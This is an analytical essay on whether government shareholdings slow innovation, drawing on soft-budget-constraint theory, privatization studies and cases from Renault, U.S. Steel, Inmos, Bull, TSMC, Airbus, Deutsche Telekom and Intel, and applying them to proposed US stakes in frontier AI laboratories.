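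Private finance can avoid rescuing slow projects because the money comes from several investors. The first investor may have nothing left for the second year, and a new one knows less about the project and wants a share of the return. The first investor then has less reason to supervise the work properly, which can make the project not worth rescuing. As a result, people with slow projects don't apply for funding. A government that also cares about jobs has even more reason than a state bank to keep funding a slow project.

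Qian and Xu (1998), in *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints*, apply this to research, where nobody knows at the start which projects are good. Investors who can stop bad projects can start one to find out whether it is good. A state that can't stop them has to choose carefully beforehand, using committees and expert reviews, which delay good projects and reject some of them.

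Suppose each project needs $10 million for research and $40 million for development, and will bring in $80 million on average. Half of the projects turn out to be expensive and need another $60 million to finish. The researchers learn which kind they have at the end of the research stage, but their funders don't find out until after development.

An inexpensive project earns $30 million, and an expensive one loses $30 million if someone finishes it. The state will finish an expensive project because, once it has spent $50 million, spending another $60 million brings in $80 million. Researchers who know that nobody will rescue them give up on an expensive project after the research stage, which limits the loss to $10 million. From 100 projects, half of them expensive, private investors make 50 × $30 million − 50 × $10 million = $1 billion, while the state's profits and losses cancel out.

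Now suppose both can screen projects in advance. Screening takes a year, which divides the value of any profit by 1.1, and the reviewers judge each project correctly with a certain probability. Private investors screen only if doing so raises the expected value of their profit.

| Reviewers' accuracy | Good projects rejected by the state, out of 50 | State's profit | Private investors' profit | State's shortfall |
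|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | $1,091 million | $1,182 million | 8% |
| 70% | 15 | $545 million | $1,000 million | 45% |
| 60% | 20 | $273 million | $1,000 million | 73% |

The soft budget constraint wastes most of the value when reviewers are barely better than chance, but little when they know what to look for. Private investors do just as well when reviewers are 60% accurate as when they are 70% accurate, because the investors stop relying on reviewers and use the research stage to sort the projects.

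The same problem discourages a state from trying several approaches to one goal at once. In the example, each approach that turns out badly costs private investors $10 million and the state $30 million. Qian and Xu find that a centralized economy may run fewer projects in parallel, particularly when the outcome is very uncertain and the research stage is cheap, which is when trying many approaches is most useful.

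Qian and Xu argue that their theory explains why centralized economies did badly in computers but not in nuclear technology or aerospace. Maskin and Xu add that engineers understood the physics of flight from the start, while computer science was still new when the Soviet Union began building computers. The history is consistent with this theory, but the Soviet military also gave rockets and nuclear weapons the best people and materials, which could explain much of the pattern.

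*A Myth of Soft Budget Constraints in Socialist Economies* argues that budget constraints in socialist states were mostly no softer than in developed countries. In its account, these states did not rescue everyone but subsidized selected industries at the expense of others, an industrial policy that succeeded in China and Vietnam and failed in the Soviet Union. If so, how well a state chooses which industries to subsidize may matter more than whether it can stop subsidizing them.

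Drug research also provides some evidence. Guo, Huang and colleagues, in *Disruptive Innovation and R&D Ownership Structures*, find that pharmaceutical companies with more research alliances invent more new drugs. The theory predicts this if outside partners make it easier to abandon failures, but the same pattern would appear if the best companies attracted the most partners.

### Which kind of task frontier AI is

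Frontier AI development includes both scaling up known designs and finding new training methods. Scaling up resembles aerospace. Laboratories can forecast much of the result from smaller training runs, and most of the cost is chips and electricity, so a competent committee could judge the plan. Finding new methods is more like early computing. Experts disagree about what will work, a small experiment costs very little compared with a full training run, and most experiments fail.

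A laboratory with a soft budget might therefore be good at building the largest model of an existing type but bad at discovering its replacement. The damage would show up late, because the laboratory could keep improving its models for a year or two with methods it already had, and outsiders who compared test scores would see little wrong.

It is less clear that the American proposals would create a soft budget. The theory is about a state that pays for projects, and none of the four proposals commits the government to funding any. S. 4825 also forbids its fund from rescuing a failing company. Government shareholding could still make voters and politicians less willing to let a laboratory fail, particularly if the payments to citizens depended on that laboratory.

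Private companies can have the same problem. A technology company that funds AI research from its own profits is a single investor with plenty of money, much like the state bank in the model. Chip suppliers that buy shares in a laboratory have a reason to keep it in business because the laboratory is also their customer. Government ownership should therefore be compared with a market in which large investors sometimes rescue bad projects too.

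Shared control also creates a risk that bad projects will continue. Maskin and Xu describe a model by David Li in which public ownership lets either the funder or the enterprise insist on continuing a project, so bad projects survive even when the funder would lose money by finishing them. A board split evenly between private and public directors could have a similar problem. If canceling a project requires a majority and continuing it requires no vote, either half of the board can keep it going.

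### France and the Renault vote

In early 2015 the French state owned 15% of the carmaker Renault but had 17.8% of the votes, because another 15%, held by Renault's Japanese partner Nissan, carried no votes. A new law, the Florange Law, gave double votes to shares held for more than two years, which would raise the state's share of the votes to 28%. A company could opt out with two-thirds of the votes at a shareholders' meeting, and Renault's board asked shareholders to do so. Renault (2015) explained that Nissan thought the change would upset the balance of their alliance and that Daimler, another partner, shared the concern.

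Three weeks before the meeting, the economy minister, Emmanuel Macron, announced that the state would spend €1.2 billion on more Renault shares. According to Reuters' *Renault vote puts ball in CEO Ghosn's court* (2015), the purchase raised the state's stake to 19.7%. The opt-out failed despite winning 60.5% of the vote.

The purchase probably decided the result. The new shares carried about 5.6% of all votes, and the opt-out fell 6.2 percentage points short. If the previous owners had kept those shares and voted with the board, the opt-out would have passed at any turnout below about 90%.

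Company insiders and French officials told Reuters that the government had acted partly because it feared Nissan would come to dominate Renault, though Macron said the government was not interventionist. Renault's chief executive, Carlos Ghosn, was merging the two companies' production, purchasing, and research and development, and had put Nissan managers in charge of all three. A union official said Renault's staff worried about Nissan's engineers taking over, and the finance ministry had similar worries.

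The state was therefore trying to influence who would lead the engineering work and in which country. That could easily slow innovation if Nissan had the better engineers. Ghosn had let each company make its own decisions, so the two had already developed separate electric cars, both of which lost money. The episode shows that a state can use its votes this way, but it provides no evidence about how many projects Renault delayed or dropped as a result.

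The French state's control over Renault had limits, although R Street, a free-market think tank, cites it as "direct, limitless political control over corporate decisions" in an argument against government stakes in AI companies. A later contract, which Renault announced in December 2015, capped the state at 17.9% of the votes on most ordinary matters, or up to 20% if turnout was unusually high. The state kept its full voting power over dividends, its own board representatives, sales of more than half of Renault's assets, takeover bids, and changes to the alliance with Nissan.

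Renault also promised not to interfere in Nissan's governance. A news report in Mediapart says that Renault in effect gave up its right to control Nissan's strategy, and that Renault's shares fell that day. Nissan had threatened to leave the alliance and was "very pleased" with the outcome. The state had spent €1.2 billion to protect Renault's position in the alliance, but Renault ended the year with less power over Nissan.

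A government's initial stake in an AI company doesn't limit the influence it can gain later. France bought more votes when it needed them, and it had already changed the law on how many votes its existing shares carried. Congress could do the same with a 5% stake.

### Washington and the Illinois steel plant

The federal government has a golden share in U.S. Steel but received no comparable block of shares with it. The government obtained the golden share when Nippon Steel bought the company for $14.1 billion in June 2025 (Fortune, 2025). It lets the president stop the company from closing or idling plants, moving jobs overseas, or withdrawing planned investments under most conditions.

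The government used this power within three months. In early September 2025, U.S. Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at its Granite City plant in Illinois and concentrate the work in Pennsylvania and Indiana. The plant had not made its own steel since 2023. U.S. Steel promised to keep paying the plant's roughly 800 workers.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told U.S. Steel that Trump would use the golden share. Two weeks after announcing its decision, the company reversed it and said it had found a way to keep supplying slabs "indefinitely". It would not discuss the government's role, but the White House confirmed that it had blocked the change by threatening a veto, according to AP's *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision to Stop Processing* (2025).

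This resembles a soft budget constraint, except that Nippon Steel's shareholders pay instead of taxpayers. A politician who values jobs can keep an activity going after its owner has decided to stop, without spending public money on a subsidy. The cost is limited in time, because the protection for Granite City expires in 2027 and the protection for the company's other plants expires in 2035.

U.S. Steel has continued to invest. *U.S. Steel pledges up to $2.5 billion in upgrades* (Dufalla, 2026) reports that the company will replace an 87-year-old rolling mill in Pennsylvania with one that can make steel for the car industry. The project is part of an $11 billion commitment through 2028. In a labor contract reached in November 2026, the company promised to invest $4.5 billion in unionized plants, according to *United Steelworkers, U.S. Steel reach agreement on labor contract* (Inside INdiana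 Business, 2026).

These sums show that a government veto doesn't have to drive a new owner away. They are weaker evidence that the veto is harmless, because the government can punish the company for breaking an investment promise. Labor experts quoted in Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) expect the federal reviews to make it harder for U.S. Steel to change its investment plans when the economy changes. They also think the union gained leverage over decisions it normally couldn't bargain about.

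A steelmaker can tolerate a slow government review of its plans because a rolling mill lasts for decades, but an AI laboratory may want to abandon a training method or move its chips to another project within weeks. A government veto over closing sites or canceling investments would therefore probably do more damage to an AI company than to a steelmaker. A veto only over the sale of the company to a foreign buyer would hardly affect its research.

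### Safeguards for a passive stake

Both governments had more power than an ordinary shareholder because they also made the rules. France wrote the law that doubled its votes. Lutnick's Commerce Department delivered the threat to U.S. Steel, and it also houses CAISI, the office that tests AI models. If the department held shares in an AI lab, its staff would be testing the models of a company whose value they were supposed to protect.

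France has long experience of this conflict. The national audit court counted almost 1,800 direct public shareholdings, worth about €100 billion, in *L'État actionnaire* (Cour des comptes, 2017). In a written question to the government, Chevrollier, an opposition member of parliament, cited the court's finding that the state often confuses its roles as overseer and shareholder (*Question N° 103052*, 2017).

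Kalash proposes a separate fund with capped or suspended votes to keep the two roles apart. Suspending the votes would deal with the problem Hart and colleagues describe, because the government would have no say over which ideas the company pursues. It would also have stopped France from voting down the opt-out.

The Renault case suggests that such a rule has to cover every share the state holds, including any it buys later. Renault's December contract did this by capping the state's total votes. A contract with the company also offers more protection than a government policy, which the government can change on its own. Congress could still override a contract by passing a law, though the company might then be able to claim compensation.

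Voting rules would not have prevented what happened at Granite City, where the government never had to cast a vote. S. 4825 would make its commission publish its votes every quarter, but that record would not include a phone call from a cabinet secretary. Requiring the government to publish any request it makes to a company it partly owns would do more to discourage such calls.

A former official responsible for the state's shareholdings once thought that legal and technical measures and more professional staff could resolve the tension between "state" and "shareholder". In a paper for Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, the official describes later deciding that the two roles are inherently incompatible.

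The French case is a serious warning, but officials there managed large voting stakes in companies that employed many voters. A non-voting stake of 5% would give US officials fewer opportunities to interfere. It would also add little to the pressure they can already apply, since Washington made Anthropic switch off two models in June 2026 without owning any of its shares.

### Statistics on ownership and innovation

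Case studies can show how a government interferes, but researchers must compare many companies to find out whether state ownership usually reduces innovation. Most of the large studies use Chinese data because China has thousands of state-owned companies and has privatized many others.

In *Intellectual Property Rights Protection, Ownership, and Innovation* (2017), Lily Fang, Josh Lerner and Chaopeng Wu studied how privatization affects innovation, measured by patents. They used a difference-in-differences method, comparing the change at privatized companies with the change at similar companies over the same years. Innovation increased after privatization, and it increased more in cities that protected intellectual property well.

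The second finding makes the first harder to interpret. A private owner in a city with good courts has more reason to invent, but also more reason to patent inventions that a state-owned company would have left unpatented. Both would raise the number of patents, but only the first would increase innovation.

Governments also choose which companies to sell. If they sell the most promising ones first, patents will rise afterward even if the new owners change nothing. In *The Real Effect of Partial Privatization on Corporate Innovation* (2020), Tan, Tian and colleagues avoided part of this problem by studying a reform that China imposed on all its listed companies from 2005. Until then, about two-thirds of these companies' shares, including most of those held by the state, could not be traded on the stock market. The reform made them tradable, which opened the way to further privatization.

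Tan and colleagues found that innovation at state-owned companies improved relative to private ones. One likely reason is that the officials in charge now had an interest in the share price. The state was still the largest owner of many of these companies, so some of the harm from state ownership seems to come from the state's goals rather than the size of its stake. If that is right, a fund managed only to increase the value of its shares should be less harmful than S. 4825's commission, whose directors could put public goals ahead of profit.

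State-owned companies also seem to get less out of their research money. In *From "Made in China" to "Innovated in China"* (2017), Shang-Jin Wei, Zhuan Xie and Xiaobo Zhang found that state-owned companies received more subsidies, while private companies produced more patents. A 1% rise in research spending was associated with a significantly larger percentage rise in patents at private companies.

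The study closest to the case of a minority stake is *State Ownership and Firm Innovation in China* (2017), by Kevin Zheng Zhou, Gerald Yong Gao and Hongxin Zhao. They followed Chinese manufacturers in two datasets. State ownership helped a company get resources for research but made it less efficient at turning them into innovations. Because of these opposing effects, companies with a minority state stake did best. Start-ups and companies in competitive industries lost less efficiency.

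Frontier AI is a competitive industry with young companies, so this suggests that a small government stake could help. But the benefit came from resources that the Chinese state controls, such as funding and permits. A donated stake brings an American laboratory no money, so it would have to bring something else, such as faster approval for power plants, to produce the same benefit.

### Results from outside China

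Federico Munari and Maurizio Sobrero's *The Effects of Privatization on R&D Investments and Patent Productivity* (2003) tracked 35 companies that nine European countries wholly or partly privatized between 1980 and 1997. After privatization, the companies spent less on research relative to their size but produced more and better patents. The state had apparently been paying for a good deal of unproductive research, though it may also have been funding basic science that never led to patents.

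Stefano Clò, Massimo Florio and Francesco Rentocchini found a more favorable result for state ownership in *Firm Ownership, Quality of Government and Innovation* (2020), a study of patenting by telecommunications companies around the world. State-owned companies did better in countries with good public institutions. This fits Hart and colleagues' theory that the case for public ownership weakens when politicians use companies to reward their supporters.

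Filippo Belloc challenges the conventional view more directly in *Innovation in State-Owned Enterprises* (2014). He argues that when state-owned companies fail to innovate, the cause is bad management incentives and political interference, which a government could correct, rather than state ownership itself. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but much depends on whether a particular government will correct these problems, and the U.S. Steel episode is not a promising sign.

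A change in private ownership can also have a large effect on innovation. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), Shai Bernstein compared American companies that went public with others that had planned to but withdrew. To separate the effect of listing from other differences between the companies, he used swings in the market shortly after each one filed its plans. Listing reduced citations to later patents, a measure of their quality, by about 40%, and many of the best inventors left. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so any later slowdown there could be due to the listing rather than the government.

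### How far the results apply to a frontier laboratory

The privatization studies measure what happens when a state gives up control of a company, while most of the other studies compare companies with different levels of state ownership. The American proposals would do the reverse of privatization. The effects may not be symmetrical, because a private laboratory would start with staff and habits that a state-owned factory never had. Some of those staff and habits would survive a change of owner, at least for a while. But researchers can leave much faster than a factory can change its culture, so the losses could come sooner than the gains from privatization did.

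The amount of control differs even more. The government or the Communist Party appointed the managers of a typical Chinese state-owned company, and their promotion depended on pleasing officials. S. 4825 comes closer to that than any other American proposal, but its commission would still share control with private owners. A non-voting 5% stake is so different from full state control that studies of the latter provide almost no evidence about its effect.

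Patents are a poor measure of innovation, partly because laboratories keep much of their work secret. Chinese local governments have also paid companies to apply for patents, which rewards quantity over quality. Citations help separate important patents from trivial ones, but they take years to accumulate.

None of the studies measures how fast research advances, which is what matters in a race. If a state-owned company produces 20% fewer patents, its research could be advancing 20% more slowly, which would shrink the United States' lead over China by up to 2.4 months each year. The company could also be advancing at the same pace but exploring fewer alternative approaches, which might not affect the lead until further progress depended on an approach it had neglected.

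## State-owned firms in earlier technology races

Market shares and delivery dates are a more direct measure than patents of whether a company is keeping up with its rivals. Governments have owned all or part of several chip, computer, aircraft and telephone network companies that were trying to catch up with a foreign leader. A recent example is Intel, whose largest shareholder has been the US government since August 2025.

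### Inmos

The British government set up the chipmaker Inmos in 1978 through the National Enterprise Board, a state holding company, and promised it £50 million. The founders planned to sell memory chips first, in competition with Intel. About five years later they would bring out the transputer, a microprocessor designed to share the work on one problem with many others like it.

Inmos's founders made the technical decisions, but politicians controlled the money. In *Inmos and the Transputer*, Barron (1998), one of the founders, recalls that the board split the £50 million in half and assured them that the second half was a formality. Then Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives won the 1979 election, and the company got the other £25 million only after about 18 months of public argument. The delay set back the British side, which was developing the transputer, by more than a year. The new government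 also required the company to put its factory in South Wales, but let it choose the location there.

Inmos still did well in memory chips. Barron, who is not a neutral source, says it took about 60% of the world market for static memory, the fast kind that computers of the time needed, and drove Intel out of that market. Inmos was slow to make a profit, and a ministerial answer in Hansard (1984), the record of parliamentary proceedings, gives a loss of £13.8 million for 1983.

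In July 1984 the government agreed to sell its 76% stake to Thorn EMI, a British conglomerate. According to the minister's statement in Hansard, the price was £95 million and the public investment had been £65 million, plus some guarantees. British retail prices had risen by almost 80% since 1978. If the three payments that made up the investment came in 1978, 1980 and 1983, they were worth about £94 million in 1984 money, so the taxpayer roughly broke even.

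None of the £95 million went to Inmos, which needed new capital to develop its next products. Thorn EMI knew little about chips and couldn't afford to fund a chipmaker. Inmos soon lost half of its transputer design team. It never had good compilers, the software that lets customers program a chip in an ordinary programming language. According to The Chip Letter's *Inmos and the Transputer* (2023), the company's last transputer never reached production. In 1989 Thorn EMI sold Inmos to SGS-Thomson, which the French and Italian states largely owned.

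Inmos's worst shortage of money came after privatization, so the usual story that a hostile government starved it of funds is only partly right. The company also had internal problems. Its British and American halves were really two start-ups that distrusted each other, and a faulty machine made some of its memory chips unreliable. Without state money there would probably have been no transputer, because Barron's American partner had planned a $12.5 million company and had little interest in the British half.

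A frontier laboratory that depended on the government for its next funding round would run the same risk at every election. None of the American proposals would create that dependence directly, but S. 4825's separation clause would leave laboratories with fewer alternatives if a new administration turned against the industry.

### Bull

The French computer maker Bull received far more public money than Inmos and did worse. It was already losing money when France nationalized it in 1982. A former chief executive told a French newspaper, in an interview summarized by Tech Monitor, that nationalization had forced Bull to break with its American partner Honeywell when 60% of Bull's products came from the United States. Bull later depended on the Japanese company NEC for its largest mainframes, according to Tech Monitor, so nationalization did not free it from foreign technology.

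Bull earned a net profit in 1988 but none in the next four years. It lost 6.79 billion francs in 1990, more than half of it a restructuring charge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Groupe Bull SA* (1991). Replying to a member of parliament in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 7003*, the government put Bull's losses over the three years to 1992 at 15 billion francs. That is more than the 13.5 billion in capital that the state and the state-owned France Télécom had given it since nationalization. In 1993 they committed another 11.1 billion.

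European law limits state aid to companies, so the European Commission considered whether a private investor would have paid. It concluded in *Commission Decision of 12 October 1994 concerning the grant of State aid* (1994) that one would not have. IBM, a small shareholder, had declined to take part and let its stake fall from 5.68% to 2.1%. NEC did invest, but the Commission noted that NEC's stake also gave it access to public contracts in France and the rest of Europe.

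France argued that closing Bull would cost more than rescuing it, an example of a soft budget constraint. The Commission replied that a shareholder can lose only the capital it has put in, and that France had confused its role as owner with its responsibility for social policy by counting all of Bull's debts as its own.

Cheap personal computers were hurting mainframe makers everywhere, and IBM also lost money in 1991 and 1992. But IBM still generated enough cash to pay for its own investments in both 1990 and 1992. Tech Monitor reported that Hewlett-Packard, ICL and NCR all stayed profitable in 1991. The market alone cannot explain why Bull struggled so much more than these rivals. If France had not intervened, a foreign company might well have bought Bull, as Fujitsu bought most of Britain's ICL in 1990.

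Privatizing Bull evidently did not remove the expectation of a rescue. By the time the state's holding had fallen to 2.9%, the company was in trouble again, and in 2004 the Commission approved another €517 million in aid, according to Agence Europe's *Commission authorises aid to Bull group* (2004). A government can also feel obliged to save an AI laboratory in which it owns no shares, if the country's army or hospitals depend on the laboratory's models.

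France bought Bull back on March 31, 2026, for up to €404 million. The company has about 3,000 employees and builds supercomputers for AI and nuclear weapons research. The economy minister called the purchase a step toward "technological sovereignty" (AFP, *French state buys nuclear supercomputer firm*, 2026).

### The Soviet copy of IBM's System/360

In the Soviet Union, the state owned every computer factory, and ministries chose the designs. Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow finished an original machine, the BESM-6, in 1967. It performed about a million operations a second, roughly a third of the speed of the best American computer, which was three years older. But Soviet factories made many kinds of computer, and software written for one would not run on another.

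At the end of the 1960s the Soviet leadership decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of compatible computers, mainly because so many programs already existed for it. Lebedev opposed the decision, and some engineers wanted to work with Britain's ICL instead.

The Soviet copies ran IBM software, which was the plan's immediate aim, but the Soviet Union did not catch up with IBM. IBM delivered its first System/360 in 1965, and the Soviet version went into production in about 1972. By then IBM had replaced the System/360 with the System/370, which it first delivered in 1971. Soviet factories began to match the System/370 in about 1977, so the lag had shrunk only from about seven years to six. A follower that copies everything should expect to stay behind, since it can't start copying a machine until the leader has finished it.

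Soviet factories had trouble making reliable chips and disk drives, and Western export controls kept better parts out. Home-grown designs would have faced the same limits. They might still have done better, as people who regret the decision assume, but the original computers that the Soviet military kept funding after 1970 did not close the gap with the United States either.

### TSMC

The Taiwanese government provided 48% of the capital for TSMC in 1987, close to the 50% stake proposed in the Sanders bill. TSMC now earns about 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue and makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips.

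The Taiwanese government's stake helped fund a new company, TSMC. According to Chris Miller's *Chip War* (2022), the Dutch company Philips contributed $58 million, production technology and patent licenses for another 27.5%, and ministers pressed rich Taiwanese families to buy the rest. Miller regards TSMC as a state project from the beginning, but the government hired Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, and let him run it. Chang planned to make only chips that other companies had designed, so that customers wouldn't have to fear TSMC as a competitor.

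TSMC started about two generations behind the leading chip manufacturers. It had a known technical path to follow, although its business model was new, and it had to win orders from American chip designers who had no reason to favor a Taiwanese supplier. Taiwan's government later sold most of its shares and now holds about 6%.

Private investors might not have built TSMC without the government. Texas Instruments and Intel had both turned Chang down, and the Taiwanese families needed persuading. But state backing alone did not produce TSMC's success, since the government research institute that supplied its first plant also spun off two chipmakers that were less successful. UMC, started in 1980, became a large company but gave up on the most advanced chips in 2018. Vanguard, started in 1994, lost money on memory chips and had to abandon them.

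### Airbus

France and West Germany founded Airbus in 1970 to compete with American aircraft makers. A state-owned company held the French half, and private firms backed by federal money held the German half. Spain and Britain joined later. France, Germany and Spain together still own about a quarter of the company.

Governments also provided launch aid, which is a loan for developing a new aircraft. Airbus repays the loan from sales of that aircraft, and doesn't have to repay it in full if the aircraft doesn't sell. Launch aid covered most of the cost of the early models, but a 1992 agreement with the United States capped it at a third. Douglas Irwin and Nina Pavcnik found in *Airbus versus Boeing Revisited* (2004) that aircraft prices rose by about 3.7% after the agreement, which suggests that the subsidies had lowered prices as well as keeping Airbus in business.

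Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, by 305 to 281. In 2024 it delivered 766 to Boeing's 348, although by then Boeing was suffering from the effects of two fatal 737 MAX crashes, production limits imposed after a later accident, and a strike. The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first airliner with fully digital flight controls. Without public money, Europe would probably have had no large aircraft maker, because private investors were unwilling to carry losses for decades.

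R Street concedes that Airbus succeeded in the market but blames government ownership for the trouble with the A380, its largest aircraft. In 2006 production fell about two years behind schedule. R Street puts the initial loss at $7 billion and describes how the French president and the German chancellor then negotiated over whose factories would lose jobs. Airbus's chief executive called political interference "a poison". (R Street names the parent company as the Eastern Air Defense Sector, which is an American military unit. The parent was EADS.)

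The immediate cause of the A380's delay was wiring that didn't fit, because engineers in Hamburg and Toulouse had used different versions of the same design software. National governments wanted work in their own countries, which made such a mistake more likely. But Boeing, which had no government shareholder, also spread design work among suppliers around the world, and its 787 reached its first customer more than three years late, in 2011. The quarrel over job cuts is therefore better evidence of political harm than the delay.

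In 2013 the governments gave up most of their special influence over Airbus's management but kept their shares. The company has done well since, so a state can keep its stake after giving up political control.

### Deutsche Telekom

R Street argues that partial state ownership made Deutsche Telekom, Germany's main telephone company, keep relying on its copper network while other countries moved ahead. Germany sold the first shares in 1996 and kept 74%. The company raised about 20 billion marks from private investors and received no new money from the state, which now owns about 28%.

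Germany did fall behind in fiber. European Commission figures show that in 2023 fiber reached about 30% of German homes and about 81% of French ones. But the French state owns about 23% of Orange, the main French telephone company. R Street contrasts Germany with the "competitive markets in Scandinavia", but the Swedish state owns about 40% of Telia and the Norwegian state owns 54% of Telenor. Britain's BT has had no government shareholder since 1993, and it too preferred to upgrade its copper lines. Only about 7% of British homes could get full fiber at the start of 2019.

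R Street's claim that Germany consistently trailed in broadband also depends on the measure. At the end of 2009 Germany had about 30 fixed broadband subscriptions per 100 people, compared with an average of about 23 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. German copper lines were good enough that many customers saw little reason to pay for fiber.

Deutsche Telekom's history supports R Street's view better than the comparison R Street makes. In 2007 the German government, still a major shareholder, changed the law to protect the company's new high-speed network from rules that would have let competitors use it. The European Court of Justice ruled against Germany in 2009. Deutsche Telekom had also inherited most of the country's cable television network and did not finish selling it until 2003, which delayed competition from cable. The company's former monopoly probably did more harm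 than the government's stake, but a government that owns part of a company has a reason to protect what is left of that company's monopoly.

Deutsche Telekom has competed hard in the United States, where German politicians had little power to protect it. It owns about half of T-Mobile US, which grew from a distant fourth among American mobile networks to a serious rival of Verizon and AT&T.

### The federal stake in Intel

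The US government bought 433.3 million new Intel shares at $20.47 each in August 2025, according to an Intel press release. That came to $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the company. Evertiq's *US government takes 9.9% stake in Intel* (2025) reports that $5.7 billion came from grants that Intel had won but not yet received, and $3.2 billion from a program for making secure chips for the military. Intel's shareholders therefore gave up part of their ownership for money that the company had, for the most part, already won, though the deal made the payment more certain.

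The US government has no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. According to RCR Wireless' *U.S. takes 10% stake in Intel in landmark deal*, it can also buy another 5% of Intel within five years if the company's stake in its foundry (manufacturing) business falls below 51%. This makes it costly for Intel to sell its factories and only design chips, which some investors wanted. CFA Institute's *How US State Capital Is Reshaping Strategic Supply Chains* (2026) lists this restriction as a benefit of the deal. A similar clause would make it harder for an AI laboratory to drop a line of research that the government favored.

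The US government's stake in Intel was worth about $36 billion on April 24, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Government Stake in Intel Has Jumped 300% to $36 Billion* (2026), which implies a price of $83 a share. That summer, in the podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Patterson and Mallaby said the share price had risen almost 400% since the deal, far more than the index of chip companies.

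Some of the government's gain came from buying the shares at a discount. Intel closed at $24.80 on the day of the announcement, which gave the government an immediate paper profit of $1.9 billion (Price and Liedtke, 2025, *Trump’s Intel deal has already given the government a $1.9 billion gain*). Even without the discount, the gain would have been large, because the shares rose 235%, from $24.80 to $83.

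A rough event study suggests that the announcement had little effect on Intel's share price. The shares rose 5.5% on August 22, but the market rose 1.5% that day because the head of the Federal Reserve had hinted at lower interest rates. If Intel normally moves one and a half times as much as the market, the abnormal return was about 3%. That probably understates the deal's effect, because reports of the talks had been circulating since August 14. The shares rose about 12% from the day before those reports to August 22, but that includes the effect of a $2 billion investment by the Japanese company SoftBank, announced on August 18.

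Nearly all of the later rise came after investors knew about the stake, so they must have been responding to other news. The stake might still have caused some of that news. Mallaby describes a New York Times report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called technology leaders, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, to urge them to use Intel. Such calls are hard to ignore because Lutnick also decides on export permits.

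**Customers and manufacturing.** Intel is trying to catch up with TSMC mainly through 18A, its newest manufacturing process. On November 18, 2026, 15 months after the deal, its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said Intel had signed its first outside customer for 18A. Stan (2026), in *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*, notes that Intel did not name the customer, and that the Japanese chip designer Socionext had already said in August that it would use an improved version of 18A. Reports have also linked Apple to 18A, but neither Apple nor Intel has confirmed a deal. Also on November 18, Microsoft agreed to use Intel's technology for joining several chips in one package.

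Tan also said that 18A's yield had reached 70%, according to *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026). Yield normally means the proportion of chips that work, but Tan did not say how Intel had measured it. *Intel Foundry completes US microelectronics prototype program* (Hsiao, 2026) reported in July that Intel had also completed a defense-backed program to make prototype chips with 18A.

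Intel had been developing 18A since 2021, so the stake can't have had much to do with the design. Demand for AI chips is the most obvious explanation for the new customers. TSMC can't make enough for everyone, so some of its customers go elsewhere. James (2026) reported in *Intel's fab roadmap examined* that Intel had canceled factories in three countries and then run out of capacity. Shilov (2026) reported in *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals* that by December 2026 customers were considering investing in Intel to secure supplies, and that its finance chief said it did not need to raise money.

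The CFA Institute article credits the government with drawing private money into Intel, first from SoftBank and then from Nvidia, which invested $5 billion. SoftBank's investment came four days before the government's, though after the first reports of the government's talks. Nvidia's chief executive said the administration had no part in his company's deal. The stake probably did reassure customers, who plan chips years in advance, that Washington would not let Intel fail, which is a benefit of a soft budget constraint.

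So far there is little sign that the stake has slowed Intel down. Mallaby says the company has cut about 15% of its workforce since the deal, although job creation was one of the aims of the law that funded the grants. Washington did not stop the cuts, though it had stopped U.S. Steel from idling part of a plant in Illinois. But Intel was already struggling when the government took its stake, and their goals have mostly coincided. A dispute over closing a factory would better test Intel's claim, reported in Yu (2026), *US backing grows, but Intel insists turnaround remains independently run*, that its turnaround is still independently run.

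The government's later stakes include mining and quantum computing companies. In July 2025, shortly before the Intel deal, the Pentagon had invested $400 million in the rare earth producer MP Materials, which then obtained $1 billion in private financing for a magnet factory. The Pentagon also promised to buy everything the factory made, which may have reassured lenders more than its shareholding did. These companies' projects are at too early a stage to judge how government ownership has affected their technology.

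### What separates the successes from the failures

The size of the state's stake explains some of the difference. The Soviet Union, which owned its firms outright, stayed furthest behind. But the state owned nearly half of TSMC when it began, and Deutsche Telekom fell further behind in fiber while the government's stake was shrinking.

| Case | State's stake | New public money | Technical decisions | Foreign customers | Technical path | Result |
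|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inmos | 76% at sale | £65 million, partly late | Founders | Many | Known for memory, new for the transputer | About 60% of static memory market by its founder's estimate; transputer abandoned |
| Bull | Majority | About 25 billion francs committed by 1993 | Managers, after the state broke the link with Honeywell | Some | Known, but the market was moving away | 15 billion francs lost in three years |
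| Soviet computers | 100% | All of it | Ministries | Few outside allied states | Known, by copying | Six to seven years behind IBM |
| TSMC | 48%, now about 6% | Almost half the starting capital | Morris Chang | Most | Known | About 70% of contract chipmaking revenue |
| Airbus | Large at first, now about a quarter | Launch aid | Company, with work divided among countries | Most | Largely known | Passed Boeing in deliveries in 2003 |
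| Deutsche Telekom (broadband) | 74%, now about 28% | None at flotation | Company | None for the German network | Known | Fiber to about 30% of homes in 2023 |
| Intel | 9.9% | $8.9 billion, mostly grants already awarded | Company | Many | Known to TSMC | First outside 18A customers in 2026 |

New money clearly mattered to Inmos, TSMC and Airbus, which might not have existed without it, but Bull also received a great deal and lost it. Independent management explains the results better, since ministries made the decisions in the worst case and Chang made them in the best. But Deutsche Telekom's managers were also largely independent, and they were slow to build fiber.

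The clearest difference between these cases is whether the firms had to win foreign customers. Airlines in Asia and chip designers in California could refuse to buy a bad product, whatever ministers in Paris or Taipei wanted. Joe Studwell calls this "export discipline" in *How Asia Works* (2013) and argues that it let East Asian governments tell which of their subsidized companies deserved more money. Inmos's memory chips passed the same test, but Bull relied heavily on French public contracts, and Soviet computer makers had captive buyers.

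This pattern is only suggestive. Four yes-or-no features can combine in 16 ways, and there are just seven cases, so some combination would likely seem to separate the winners from the losers by chance. Success may also have led to some of these features, because a company with a good product finds it easier to export and politicians are more inclined to leave it alone.

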